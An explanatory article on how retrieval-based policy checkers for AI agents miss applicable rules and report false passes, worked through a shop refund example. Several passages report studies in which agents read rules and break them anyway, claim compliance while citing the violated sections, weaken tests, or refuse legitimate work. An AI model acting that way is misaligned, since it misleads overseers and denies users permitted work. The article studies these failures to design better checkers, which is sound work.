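# Missed rules and false passes in retrieval-based policy checking

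## How a policy checker looks up its rules

A policy checker is software that decides whether a request or an action complies with a set of rules. Banks run checkers on payments, online platforms run them on posts, and companies run them on AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to do things like issue refunds or delete files. Many checkers with a large collection of rules first search it for the few that seem relevant, then judge the request against only those. If the search misses a rule that matters, the checker can give the wrong answer even when it applies the rules it found correctly.

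The running example is a shop's refund agent. Its rule library, the full set of rules that the checker has to enforce, holds 400 rules. A customer bought a jacket 20 days ago and wants the money back on a partner's card. Three rules bear on this:

- Rule P permits refunds within 60 days of purchase.
- Rule D forbids payment to an instrument that the customer did not use for the purchase.
- Rule X lifts Rule D if the original card is closed and a supervisor approves.

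The original card still works and no supervisor has approved anything, so Rule D applies and the checker should reject the request. But the search finds Rule P and misses Rule D. The checker compares the 20-day-old purchase with the 60-day limit, finds no violation and approves the refund. This is a false pass, because the request violates a rule but the checker reports it as compliant.

### Why search at all

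The obvious alternative is to include all 400 rules in the language model's prompt every time. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) describes both designs for a bank's policy manual. One includes the full text in the prompt, while the other includes only a note that the manual applies and that the agent can consult it with a search tool. The paper reports results only for the full-text design, so they don't show which works better.

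Length is the reason people usually think of first, though 400 rules are not many for a current model. Rules now attach to particular tools, tasks and tenants (the separate customers who share one system), as *LPG* (2026) points out, and a library grows with each of them. In the test policies that Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote for guard models in *SafePyramid*, about 13 extra rules added some 1,200 tokens, or word fragments, to the input. At that rate, the shop's whole refund library comes to less than 40,000 tokens. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found that five models could pick facts out of a long text almost perfectly up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, after which accuracy fell sharply. The shop's library would therefore fit, but a library of 2,000 such rules would exceed that range.

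Cost is a firmer reason, since a checker that reads everything must process every rule on every request. OpenAI offers a guard model that reads a developer's policy together with the content and returns a verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says this model "can be time and compute-intensive", and OpenAI's in-house equivalent took up as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. To limit this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the slow model reviews, rather than selecting rules. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of support agents that work from company documents, dozens of unrelated documents left accuracy intact but quadrupled the cost of serving requests.

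Irrelevant rules may also distract the model, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Eliav gave the same five models between 10 and 160 rules to follow at once, and by 80 rules no model produced a single answer that satisfied all of them. This measure is harsh, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 80 right in fewer than 2% of its answers. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) likewise found that nearly all models did distinctly worse once a prompt held more than 15 constraints. But *Instruction Capacity* (2026) argues that earlier experiments that count instructions mix two effects, because as the list gets longer, the rules under test also sit further down it. The narrower question for a checker's designer is how much 398 irrelevant rules interfere with the two that apply. Unrelated documents did no such harm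 in *Context2Agent Bench*, but the collection was small, and most of the agents' builders had discarded the irrelevant pages in advance.

### From the library to the decision

Every rule in the library has a scope condition that determines which requests the rule applies to. Rule D's scope condition covers any payment to an instrument that the customer did not use for the purchase. A rule is applicable if its scope condition is true of the request, whether or not the checker finds the rule. For the jacket, P and D are applicable, but X is not because the original card is still open.

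The next part of the pipeline is a description of the request, which the search uses to find rules. Designs differ a good deal in what this description contains. It might be the customer's last message, the whole conversation, or the command that the agent is about to send, with its amount and destination. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the full record of what the agent has done. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026), whose rules are tips for using software tools correctly, first converts the request and the list of available tools into fixed fields such as domain, action and tool category. If the refund agent's description mentions a jacket and a date but no partner's card, the search has little to connect it with Rule D.

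The retriever takes the description and selects a few rules from the library. It can be an ordinary search engine or a language model that reads a one-line summary of each rule. The guard model of Jiang and colleagues works roughly the second way. It reads short scope descriptions, picks up to five policies in one call, and only then receives their full text. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) assumes that in deployment a separate routing or search system will pick the relevant policy from the user's query.

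The selected rules go to the judge, often another language model, which compares the request with them. Some judges return a single verdict and some list every rule that the request violates. Either way, the rules that the retriever left behind play no further part. (Had the search come back empty, the system's default, which is to allow, deny or ask a person, would have decided the jacket refund.)

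The enforcement point comes last and either lets the action through or stops it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes one that sits between an agent and its tools. Any command that would change something goes to a verifier first and runs only if the verifier passes it. If the verifier blocks the command, nothing changes, and the agent receives a note of what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. Commands that only read data skip the check. PolicyGuard's verifier uses the whole policy plus a checklist for each tool, so it has no search step that could miss a rule. In a checker that does search, the enforcement point carries out whatever verdict it receives, so a false pass lets the action through just as a correct pass would.

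### How the search ranks rules

A retriever's recall is the share of applicable rules that it selects, and its precision is the share of selected rules that apply. Suppose the refund agent's retriever selects P and four rules about exchanges and gift cards that don't apply to the jacket. Two rules apply, P and D, and the retriever found only P, so recall is 1/2. One of the five selected rules applies, so precision is 1/5. The judge has a little extra to read because of the low precision. The low recall is what loses the shop money, because the retriever's miss (the applicable rule it did not select) is D, which forbids the payment.

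The older way to search is by keyword, and the standard formula is BM25, which grew out of work at London's City University in the 1980s and 1990s. It gives each rule a score by adding up one term for every word that the rule shares with the description:

rarity × f / (f + c × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the rule, L is the rule's length and A is the average rule length in the library. The constant c is usually about 1.2 to 2, and b about 0.5 to 0.8. Rarity is a logarithm. In a library of 400 rules, a word that occurs in four of them has a weight of about 4.5 and a word that occurs in 200 has a weight of about 0.7, so "refund" counts for little in a library of refund rules. The fraction limits the effect of repetition. With c at 1.2, in a rule of average length, ten occurrences of a word count only about twice as much as one. BM25 takes no account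 of meaning, so "card" in the customer's message does not match "instrument" in Rule D.

Embedding search is meant to avoid this problem. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, and it is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The system embeds all 400 rules in advance and each new description as it arrives. It then compares the lists, usually by cosine similarity. This treats each list as an arrow in space, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. Lists that point the same way score 1 and lists at right angles score 0. For the toy lists (1, 2) and (2, 1), the sum is 4, the product of the lengths is 5, and the similarity is 0.8. This method can match "card" with "instrument", but a rule can be close to a request in meaning without applying to it,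 or apply without being close. Gao and colleagues write that generic embeddings "struggle with lexical variability and fine-grained rule semantics". *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) found document search most helpful where the policy resembled the employee's request, and a rule that covers every purchase may well not resemble the request.

Both methods rank the rules from best match to worst, but neither separates the rules that apply from those that don't. The usual way to choose is a top-k cut-off, which keeps the k highest-scoring rules and drops the rest. With k at 5, every rule from sixth place down is dropped. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a section of a standard textbook, shows the effect of raising k by one: if the extra item is irrelevant, recall stays the same and precision falls; if it is relevant, both rise. Raising k therefore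 never lowers recall, but at k = 400 recall is perfect only because every rule is retrieved, which makes the search pointless. A designer chooses a value in between by weighing the amount of text to be read against the risk of misses, and usually uses the same k for all requests although the number of applicable rules varies. If eight rules apply and k is 5, the search misses at least three of them however good the ranking is.

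### Missed, misread or ignored

The refund to the partner's card could also have gone through if the judge had received Rule D but misread it, or if the agent had understood the rule and paid anyway. The focus here is on missed rules, which need to be distinguished from misread and ignored ones because the damage looks the same from outside but the fixes differ.

Models often misread a policy even when they don't have to search for its rules. Zhang and colleagues put the whole policy in the prompt, between 16 and 33 rules on average, and asked models to name exactly the rules that a conversation violated. The best model overall, GPT-5.5, did this in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that the model had to learn from the text. Exact agreement is a strict test, since a typical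 case had about six violated rules. Models matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it. When rules had exceptions, models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to trigger it, and overlooked the context that ruled it out. A judge given both D and X could similarly take a customer's statement "I never use my old card any more" to mean that the card is closed.

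The clearest evidence that agents ignore rules comes from *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 12 open models on office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule in an internal document, and pressed the agents to keep going until the work was done. The agents broke the rule in 43.6% of runs. In 98.3% of those violations, the agent had been shown the rule before it used a work tool. The researchers had a second model examine 98 violations, and in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down first. Because the tasks forced a choice between complying and finishing, the 43.6% rate is not an estimate for ordinary work, but it does show that agents can read a rule and still break it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) describes agents that find the company handbook, quote it, break it, and then report compliance, frequently citing the sections they violated.

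When a test records only the final outcome, it is easy to blame the wrong component. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a customer-service scenario in which company policy requires other remedies before a refund. Across three set-ups with 30 trials each, the agents retrieved the current policy in 89 of 90 trials but completed the whole task in only 22, 12 and 19 of the 30 trials in each set-up. A failed search can account for at most one of the 37 failures.

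Verdict scores can also hide a decline in policy selection. Jiang and colleagues scored the two separately and varied the number of candidate policies from 10 to 50. As the number grew, their guard model's accuracy in selecting the right policy fell from about 99.4% to 97.1%, while its score for detecting unsafe behaviour rose from 86.1 to 87.9.

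## Where a rule is lost between the library and the judge

The shop's checker approved the jacket refund because Rule D, which forbids payment to another person's card, never reached the judge. The checker could have lost it at several points. The index, which is the searchable copy of the library, might not have contained Rule D. The description of the request might have left out the partner's card, or mentioned it in words that don't appear in Rule D. Rule D might have ranked sixth in a search that keeps five rules. In a checker where a language model picks rules from a table of contents, the model might have opened the wrong chapter. Raising k, the number of rules that the search returns, does nothing for a rule that isn't in the index and little for one whose deciding fact is missing from the description, though it is the usual first response to misses.

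### The rule is not in the index

A retriever searches an index, which is a copy of the rules prepared for searching. The shop's staff wrote the original rules in manuals, contracts and emails, and a person or a model has to extract them as separate rules before they can be indexed. If Rule D sits in a footnote of the finance manual and nobody extracts it, no search can return it. Testers can easily miss this loss if they compile their list of applicable rules from the index, because that list will leave out Rule D too. They would then calculate the recall for the jacket as 1/1 instead of 1/2.

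Some systems that let a model write the rules also discard rules on purpose. *RuleMem* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that derives general rules from past conversations and keeps those that score above a threshold for consistency with a language model's expectations and with stored facts. With a threshold of 0.3 or less, the system kept over-general rules that led to wrong answers. Above 0.8, it had so few rules left that it was effectively searching without them. RuleMem uses its rules to answer questions, so it can tolerate losing some. A company's payment rule is binding whether or not it matches a model's expectations, so this kind of filter is hard to justify in a policy checker.

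An index can also hold an old version of a rule. Suppose the shop shortened its refund period from 60 days to 14 last week, but the index still has the old text. The search finds Rule P, the judge applies it correctly, and the 20-day-old jacket passes.

Indexing software often cuts documents into pieces, and a cut can separate a rule from its exception. If the search returns Rule D without Rule X, the checker blocks a refund that a supervisor has properly approved, and the customer will probably complain. Losing the exception to a permission is more dangerous. If one piece permits refunds within 60 days and the next excludes final-sale items, a search that returns only the first piece leads to a false pass.

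AgentGuard, a set of rules for coding agents, avoids this by storing the exception inside the rule. In *AGENTGUARD* (2026), Dai and Wang give each rule five fields: when it applies, what the agent must not do, the exception, what to do instead, and the stage of work. The system merges a specific rule into a similar general one only if the exceptions are kept. This helps when the exception is known when the rule is written. If another department later adds an exception in its own manual, someone still has to link it to the rule.

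Other rules may not make up for a missing one. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) removed rules one at a time from Sentinel, a seven-rule checker for office agents. Without the information-flow rule, the share of violations that Sentinel caught fell by 35 percentage points, and it lost detection in all four categories that depended on that rule.

### The description leaves out the deciding fact

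Suppose the payment tool identifies the partner's card only as "method 4471". Rule D still applies, since the customer did not pay with that card, but nothing in the request shows this. The retriever therefore has no basis for selecting Rule D, and even if it did select it, the judge could not detect that the payment breaks the rule.

Wu and Gong built a test, PhantomPolicy, around this situation. In one case, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with harmless names, but one contains pay guidance that only HR and management may see. The company's records include that restriction, but the agent's tools don't show it. The test has 60 such violations, in eight categories, and 60 safe cases built on similar actions. The researchers ran five models, three from the GPT-5 series and two from Claude 4.6, and told them to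 be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions. Human reviewers then read all 600 records of the agents' actions.

Without any policy in the prompt, the agents committed a violation in 286 of the 300 risky runs, or 95.3%. When the prompt included the organisation's general rules but not the facts about particular files and people, violations fell to 122 of 300 runs, or 40.7%. The rate by model ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

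The 40.7% matters more for a checker, because in those runs no search could have lost a rule. The agents lacked the deciding facts, so it is harder to say how they avoided the other violations. They may have picked up hints in the user's wording or become generally more careful. The published counts cover violations but not needless refusals, so they don't show how much useful work any extra caution prevented.

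A connection to the company's records can supply facts missing from the description, which a better retriever can't do. Sentinel looks up each file and recipient in a database of contacts, documents and projects before the agent acts. Wu and Gong compared it with a simple filter that searches the visible text for things like salary terms and sums of money. Sentinel judged 93.0% of the runs correctly, and the filter 68.8%. The filter caught only about 40% of the violations because most of them contained no suspicious words.

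Sentinel had a complete database, which few companies have. In a separate experiment, where Sentinel initially caught every violation, the researchers deleted contacts and documents at random. Sentinel caught 86.8% of violations on average with 90% of the records left, and 51.6% with half of them left. Deleting only the best-connected outside contact lowered the detection rate by 23.3 points, while 8 of the 26 critical records made no difference when deleted individually.

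Sometimes the system has the relevant fact but leaves it out of the search. In another PhantomPolicy case, the agent reads a document that partners may see, then a confidential quarterly report, and then emails a combined summary to a partner. Both reads are harmless, but the email is a violation because some of its content comes from the confidential report. A description that covers only the email omits that source. The refund agent has the same weakness if the customer mentioned the partner's card five messages ago and the search uses only the latest message.

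### The request and the rule use different words

A retriever may fail to match a specific request to a generally worded rule, even when a person would see the connection at once. For example, Rule D covers an "instrument", and the customer writes "put it on Sam's Visa".

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with RuleWorld, a test containing 4.94 million invented rules, such as one under which anybody who enters a forest catches fire. The rules use placeholders and the questions name particular characters, so the wording matches only weakly. Because the rules are nonsense, a model can't answer from general knowledge and has to find the right one. The table gives recall for rules written in ordinary language. The search returns exactly as many rules as the question needs in the first three rows, and 100 in the last row.

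| Rules in the library | Embedding search | BM25 | Both combined | DynaRule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 53% | 51% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 44% | 38% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 22% | 37% | 30% | 90% |
| 10,000, with 100 returned | 46% | 50% | 59% | 96% |

All three ordinary methods get worse as the library grows, because more rules compete for the same places in the results. Returning 100 rules from the largest library nearly doubles the recall of the combined search, but the search still misses four in ten of the needed rules.

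DynaRule, the researchers' own method, moves the search inside the language model. It stores each rule as a pair of vectors in the model's attention memory, which normally holds the text the model is reading, and trains the model to attend to the rules it needs. At a new reasoning step, the model can emit a marker that triggers another search. This search starts from what the model has worked out so far, so it depends less on how the question was worded. Repeating an ordinary search worked less well. With 10,000 rules, two methods that alternate between searching and reasoning averaged 28% and 20% recall across ordinary language and logical notation, while DynaRule averaged 88%.

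DynaRule's results may be too favorable, because it trained on questions from the same collection of rules. With 10,000 unfamiliar rules, its share of correct final answers dropped from 57.0% to 50.2%. The ordinary methods would probably do better in a shop than they did here, because real policies make sense and embedding models have been trained on many texts about cards and refunds.

RuleMem addresses the wording gap by using rules to find facts. If someone asks why Alice missed a meeting, the useful record may be that she booked a vacation, which shares almost no words with the question. RuleMem matches the question to the conclusion of a stored rule (people with travel plans may miss events) and then searches for the rule's condition. In a test on long conversations, Zeng and colleagues found that this raised average recall of supporting facts across several memory systems from 0.56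 to 0.79. A checker has to find rules from facts, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that a rule's condition can be a better search text than the user's own phrasing of the request.

Synonyms hurt keyword search most. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) tested retrievers on short profiles of what people like, then replaced the items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by more than 89%, while the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%. People can also choose their wording to avoid a match.

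### The rule ranks below the cut-off

Even when the description matches the rule, the search returns the rule only if it ranks among the top k. Weller and colleagues proved that using a single embedding per text limits which top-k sets a search can return.

Suppose the library holds n rules and each embedding has d numbers and is scaled to length 1. For every possible set of k rules, there should be some request whose embedding scores all k of them higher than every other rule, by a gap of at least 2g. Take two different sets. One contains a rule that the other lacks, and the reverse, so the two requests have to rank that pair of rules in opposite orders, each time by at least 2g. This is possible only if the two request embeddings are themselves at least 2g apart. Balls of radius g around all the request embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + g.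 Since the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius, the number of sets can't exceed the ratio of the volumes:

number of sets of k rules ≤ (1 + 1/g)^d

The shop's 400 rules form about 83 billion sets of five. With g at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the right-hand side is 11^d, so d must be at least 11. Embeddings typically have around 1,000 numbers, so the theorem is no obstacle for the shop. The bound grows much faster with k than with n. For 10,000 documents, d must be at least 33 when k is 10 and at least 233 when k is 100.

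The accompanying test, LIMIT, alarmed people more. It has 50,000 short profiles and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with exactly two correct profiles. The best embedding models struggled to reach 20% recall even with 100 profiles returned, while BM25 was almost perfect. The theorem does not explain this failure. On a version with only 46 profiles, the researchers found that 12 numbers per profile were enough when they optimised the embeddings directly, yet real models with thousands of numbers per profile still failed.

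*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) is one of several replies that have since narrowed down the problem. Weller and colleagues had shown only how long embeddings must be, not what length is enough. The paper proves that a length of order k × log(n/k), where n is the number of rules in the library and k is the number that apply, is both necessary and sufficient for the best possible gap between the applicable rules and the rest. Because this length grows only logarithmically with n, a library can grow enormously without needing much longer embeddings. The best possible gap shrinks as k grows, to about 1/√k, which is 0.45 for sets of five rules and 0.1 for sets of 100. A search that must separate many applicable rules from the rest therefore has less room for error, however long its embeddings are.

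If the embeddings have enough capacity, the difficulty must lie in placing the request correctly among the rules. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues tested this on 20 document collections in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026). They kept the document embeddings fixed and calculated, for each query, the embedding that would best retrieve the right documents. These embeddings gave a recall above 95% on nearly all the collections, while those that models produced for the same queries rarely exceeded 50%.

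Extra training did not close the gap. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that share few words with the documents that answer them, two models reached recall of 96% and 98% on the questions they had trained on, but only 15% and 25% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that their training set-up accounts for some of this, and a better method may exist. They also built a task where a small network could retrieve everything correctly, but any learner that uses only aggregate statistics of its training data would need exponentially many steps to find that network. The task is artificial, but it shows that a good embedding can exist but be impractical to learn.

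Longer embeddings are therefore unlikely to help the shop's search retrieve Rule D. Multi-vector search is more promising because it gives each word or word fragment its own embedding. It finds the best match in the rule for each word of the request, then adds up the match scores. "Visa" can then match "instrument" without sharing an embedding with the rest of the message. On new LIMIT questions, a multi-vector model that Wikum and colleagues trained reached 99.8% recall, compared with 6.8% for the single-vector Qwen3 model. *Latent Terms* (2026) reproduced the original LIMIT ranking, with BM25 first and multi-vector models close behind.

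The advantage also has a mathematical basis. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of search problems that multi-vector embeddings of moderate size can rank correctly, but that a single embedding could only rank correctly if it were exponentially long. Nobody has shown that company policies resemble those problems. LIMIT also favours any method that can match words directly, because its questions use the same words as its profiles, while a customer's message often doesn't use the same words as the policy.

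### What a larger k costs

When a relevant rule ranks sixth and only five are returned, the simplest remedy is to return ten. If the rules are as long as those in Zhang and colleagues' test policies, even 15 extra rules would add fewer than 1,500 tokens to each request. The main worry is that the judge will do worse with the extra rules.

In *The 99% Success Paradox*, Repantis, Singh and colleagues searched a collection of newsgroup posts and raised the number retrieved per query from 10 to 100. The search then returned at least one relevant post every time, which counted as success, but the accuracy of the language model that read the results fell by 10–16%, and token costs rose tenfold. Queries had more than 500 relevant posts on average, so 100 posts drawn at random would nearly always include one.

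To detect this kind of empty success, Repantis and colleagues calculate how many relevant items a random draw of k items would contain on average. They multiply k by the average number of relevant items and divide by the size of the collection. Once the result reaches 3 to 5, even a perfect search can hardly beat chance. For the jacket, with two applicable rules among 400, it is 0.025 at k = 5 and 0.5 at k = 100. It would reach 3 only at k = 600, which is more rules than the shop has. The shop is therefore far from the point where searching becomes pointless, though the fall in accuracy is still a warning about reading many irrelevant texts.

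Their measure is also a poor fit for a checker. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the observed success rate to the random one. On a large web-search collection with 1,000 results per query, BM25 had a recall of 85.7% and a modern system 98.7%. A checker using BM25 would therefore have eleven times as many misses (14.3% against 1.3%), yet the two scores differed by only 0.20 on a scale that runs to about 13. Repantis and colleagues take this small difference as a sign of diminishing returns from better retrievers. The search for the jacket would also count as a success under "at least one relevant item", because it found Rule P.

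Evidence on guard models suggests that the first retrieved text causes most of the changes in their verdicts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson et al., 2025) tested five guard models on more than 6,000 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search. On average, the passages changed the verdict on the request in 10.9% of cases and the verdict on a chatbot's response in 8.4%. Using up to ten passages changed only slightly more verdicts than using one. For GPT-oss-20B, the least stable model on responses, the share of verdicts changed rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight.

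Most of the models changed fewer verdicts on responses when the passages were random than when they were relevant. That is a problem for retrieval, because the rules a retriever returns by mistake tend to look relevant. However, the passages were encyclopedia text that had no bearing on the verdict, whereas a judge needs some of the rules it receives. These results give little reason to avoid going from five retrieved rules to ten. They can't show whether retrieving 100 would be safe, and even 100 would miss Rule D if it ranks 150th.

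### The model opens the wrong group

Some checkers use a language model, rather than similarity scores, to choose headings from a table of contents. The model can recognize that "Sam's Visa" concerns payment, which an embedding might miss. But the checker loses every rule under the headings the model doesn't choose. If the shop files Rule P under "Refunds" and Rule D under "Payments", a model that opens only "Refunds" will miss Rule D, however many refund rules it reads.

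AgentGuard works this way. Dai and Wang analysed 461 records of coding agents misbehaving and condensed them into 15 detailed rules, which they grouped under five headings:

- understanding the task and finding files
- running commands and recovering from failures
- changing the project
- changing files, version control and outside systems
- producing and reporting results

Under its main instructions, the agent must identify the type of work, choose the matching heading and load the relevant detailed rules before it uses a tool. If the task is to fix a bug, for example, the agent opens the heading for project changes. If it then considers editing the test that exposed the bug, it loads the rule on tests, which forbids weakening a test unless the task is to correct that test.

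The boundaries between headings are not always clear. Editing a configuration file by running a command is both a command and a project change, and possibly a file system change too. AgentGuard lets an agent open several headings during a task, which reduces the risk of missing a rule. Some risk remains because the same model that is about to make the mistake also decides which rules to read, and nothing blocks the action if it reads the wrong ones.

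Dai and Wang tested the system on 100 new tasks, each with a step designed to provoke bad behaviour, and ran each task three times. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. They do not report how often the agent chose the wrong heading, so the remaining failures could involve rules that the agent never loaded or rules that it loaded and ignored. With the system, the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which a count of missed rules would not show.

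With only five headings, a checker could open two or three whenever the choice is unclear. It could also file a rule under every heading where it might apply, so Rule D would appear under both "Refunds" and "Payments". Someone then has to keep the copies consistent, or one will go out of date.

### When a decision needs several rules

Many decisions depend on more than one rule. If the customer's original card really is closed, for example, the judge needs Rule D, Rule X, and perhaps a third rule that defines who counts as a supervisor. If the search finds each needed rule with probability r, independently of the others, it finds all m needed rules with probability r^m. When r is 0.9, this probability is 0.73 for three rules and 0.43 for eight. To find all three in 95% of cases, the search would need a recall of about 0.983 for each.

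In practice, the searches are rarely independent. Rules D and X use similar words and probably sit under the same heading, so a description tends to find both or miss both, depending on whether it mentions the card. This correlation makes the chance of finding all m rules higher than r^m, up to a maximum of r. A small k can lower that chance, because each rule retrieved leaves one less place for the others. The chance of missing at least one rule can't exceed the sum of the chances of missing each one, so for three rules at 0.9 the chance of finding all of them is between 0.70 and 0.90. For eight rules the range is 0.20 to 0.90, so the independence assumption matters much more.

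In RuleWorld, with 1,000 rules and the combined search, a small model correctly answered 82% of questions that needed one rule, 53% of those that needed two to four, and 32% of those that needed five to eight. If it had an independent 82% chance of handling each rule correctly, it would score roughly 56% and 28% on the multi-rule questions, close to the actual results. With 10,000 rules it scored 60%, 41% and 22%, but independence would predict only about 24% and 4% for the multi-rule questions. Errors in the larger library therefore seem to cluster in particular questions. The scores also include mistakes in applying the rules, so they don't isolate the effect of rules the search missed.

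The same set-up did far worse on questions that needed a chain of rules. In the library of 1,000, Yu and colleagues found that it answered 16% of questions correctly when one rule's conclusion triggered the next, and at most 2% with three or four steps. The search ran once, on the original question, which didn't state the intermediate conclusions that would match the later rules.

When a refund breaks three separate prohibitions, the judge needs to receive only one of them to fail it. With a recall of 0.9 for each rule, the search misses all three in one case in 1,000 if the misses are independent, but in one case in ten if they always occur together. So the correlation that helps the judge receive a rule together with its exception also makes overlapping prohibitions a weaker safeguard. The jacket refund broke only Rule D, so missing that one rule was enough to cause a false pass.

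## Why a missed rule is reported as a pass

The checker approved the jacket refund after finding no violation among the five rules that the search returned, out of the shop's 400. Finding no violation shows that there is none if the search returned every rule that could apply. This search could have missed one, so the checker did not establish that the shop's rules allowed the refund.

### From "none found" to "none exists"

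Computer scientists worked out the logic of this step in the 1970s, because databases depend on it. An airline's database lists the flights that exist and leaves out those that don't. If it has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, the clerk concludes that the airline doesn't fly that route. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, used a similar example to explain the closed-world assumption, under which anything the database doesn't state or imply is taken to be false. Under the alternative, the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the answer unknown.

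Reiter compared closed-world and open-world answers using a table of four teachers and three students. The table lists four pairs, two of which show teachers a and b teaching student B. If someone asks who doesn't teach B, the closed-world answer is c and d. The open-world answer is nobody, because nothing in the table rules out that c or d teaches B. To get c and d without the closed-world assumption, the table would have to include the eight missing pairs as explicit negative facts, and in a realistic database negative facts far outnumber positive ones. Leaving them out saves a lot of work, but Reiter warned that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If the school doesn't know whether a teaches C and leaves that pair out, the closed-world answer will be that a doesn't.

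Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described the matching rule of inference: a program may conclude "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. For the shop, let V mean that a refund violates some rule, and let v1 to v400 mean that it violates rule 1, rule 2 and so on. The library provides 400 ways to prove V and no way to prove its opposite. Clark's solution was to treat the listed ways as the only ways, which gives what he called the completed database:

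V if and only if v1 or v2 or … or v400

Negating both sides gives the condition for a pass:

not V if and only if not v1 and not v2 and … and not v400

The checker can reject a refund once it finds one violated rule and confirms that no exception lifts it, but it can correctly pass a refund only if all 400 terms are false. In the jacket case, the checker evaluated five terms and treated the other 395 as false, including the one for Rule D.

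Clark showed that the negation as failure rule is sound, meaning that whatever it infers follows from the completed database. Jaffar and colleagues proved the converse for the same kind of logic program in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (1983). Both results concern proof attempts that finish and fail. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* notes that a program whose attempt never ends may not conclude anything. A top-k search stops after k rules, so the checker treats an unfinished attempt as a failed one.

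A search can be complete without reading everything. If an airline sorts its flights by departure city, a clerk can look up Vancouver and ignore the rest, because the sorting guarantees that no Vancouver flight is filed elsewhere. Ranking by similarity doesn't guarantee that the low-ranked items are irrelevant.

These passes are also provisional. The textbook explains that under negation as failure, learning more can cancel a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. If the retriever adds Rule D to the five selected rules, the jacket's pass becomes a rejection, even though the request hasn't changed.

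*The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (Kowalski, 1989) describes the same difficulty in turning the 1981 British Nationality Act into a program. A statute lists ways to acquire a status, and negation as failure treats the list as complete, whether or not the lawmakers meant it to be. Sometimes they did, as in section 37(4), which states that nobody can be a Commonwealth citizen except under the Act. Kowalski proposed that programmers declare when they have listed every clause for a concept, and that the program draw negative conclusions only about those concepts.

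A shop could make that declaration for its library if someone has checked that the 400 rules include every refund rule. It can't do so for the five rules the retriever selected for the jacket without knowing that none of the other 395 applies, and the search was meant to establish that.

### "Not forbidden" and "expressly allowed"

Philosophers of law and ethics distinguish two meanings of "permitted". A person has weak permission to do something if no rule forbids it, and strong permission if a rule grants it. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew this distinction in his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. In the chapter *The Analysis of Norms*, he leaves open whether "may" means anything more than the absence of "must not", so he gives permission its own symbol.

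Strong permission isn't final either. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) deals with rules that other rules can override. In its logic, strong permission can come from a rule that expressly permits an act or from a "defeater", a rule that only blocks a contrary conclusion. An express permission is sufficient reason to conclude that the act is allowed, but an opposing obligation can still defeat it.

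The shop's Rule P is an express permission of this kind, but Rule D overrides it for the jacket. Without Rule D, nothing in the shop's library would forbid paying the partner's card, so the customer would have weak permission for that part of the request. But the checker had only failed to find a prohibition, which does not establish even weak permission, because weak permission requires that no prohibition exists.

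Finding Rule P made the mistake harder to notice. If the checker had reported that no rule matched, someone might have looked again. Instead, it correctly applied a real rule and reported that the refund was within the 60-day limit, so a reviewer has no reason to suspect that the shop also has a rule about cards.

### Four decisions instead of two

A checker that can only output "violation" or "no violation" has to report strong permission, weak permission and a failed search all as "no violation". Access-control systems, which decide who may open which files or records, have long used more than two outputs. A current example is *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from the industry standards body OASIS that generalises its older XACML standard.

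In ACAL, each rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and a condition, which serves as a scope condition. If the condition is true, the rule returns its effect. If the condition is false, the rule returns NotApplicable. If an error prevents the system from evaluating the condition, the rule returns Indeterminate. A combining algorithm then merges the results. Under the deny-overrides algorithm, a single Deny outweighs any number of Permits. The table shows how the four decisions would look at the shop.

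| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Permit | The customer wants the refund on the original card after 20 days. Rule P applies and no rule returns Deny. |
| Deny | The customer wants the refund on the partner's card, so Rule D applies. |
| NotApplicable | The customer wants to change a delivery address, and no rule in the library covers addresses. |
| Indeterminate | The payment database is down, so the system can't evaluate Rule D. |

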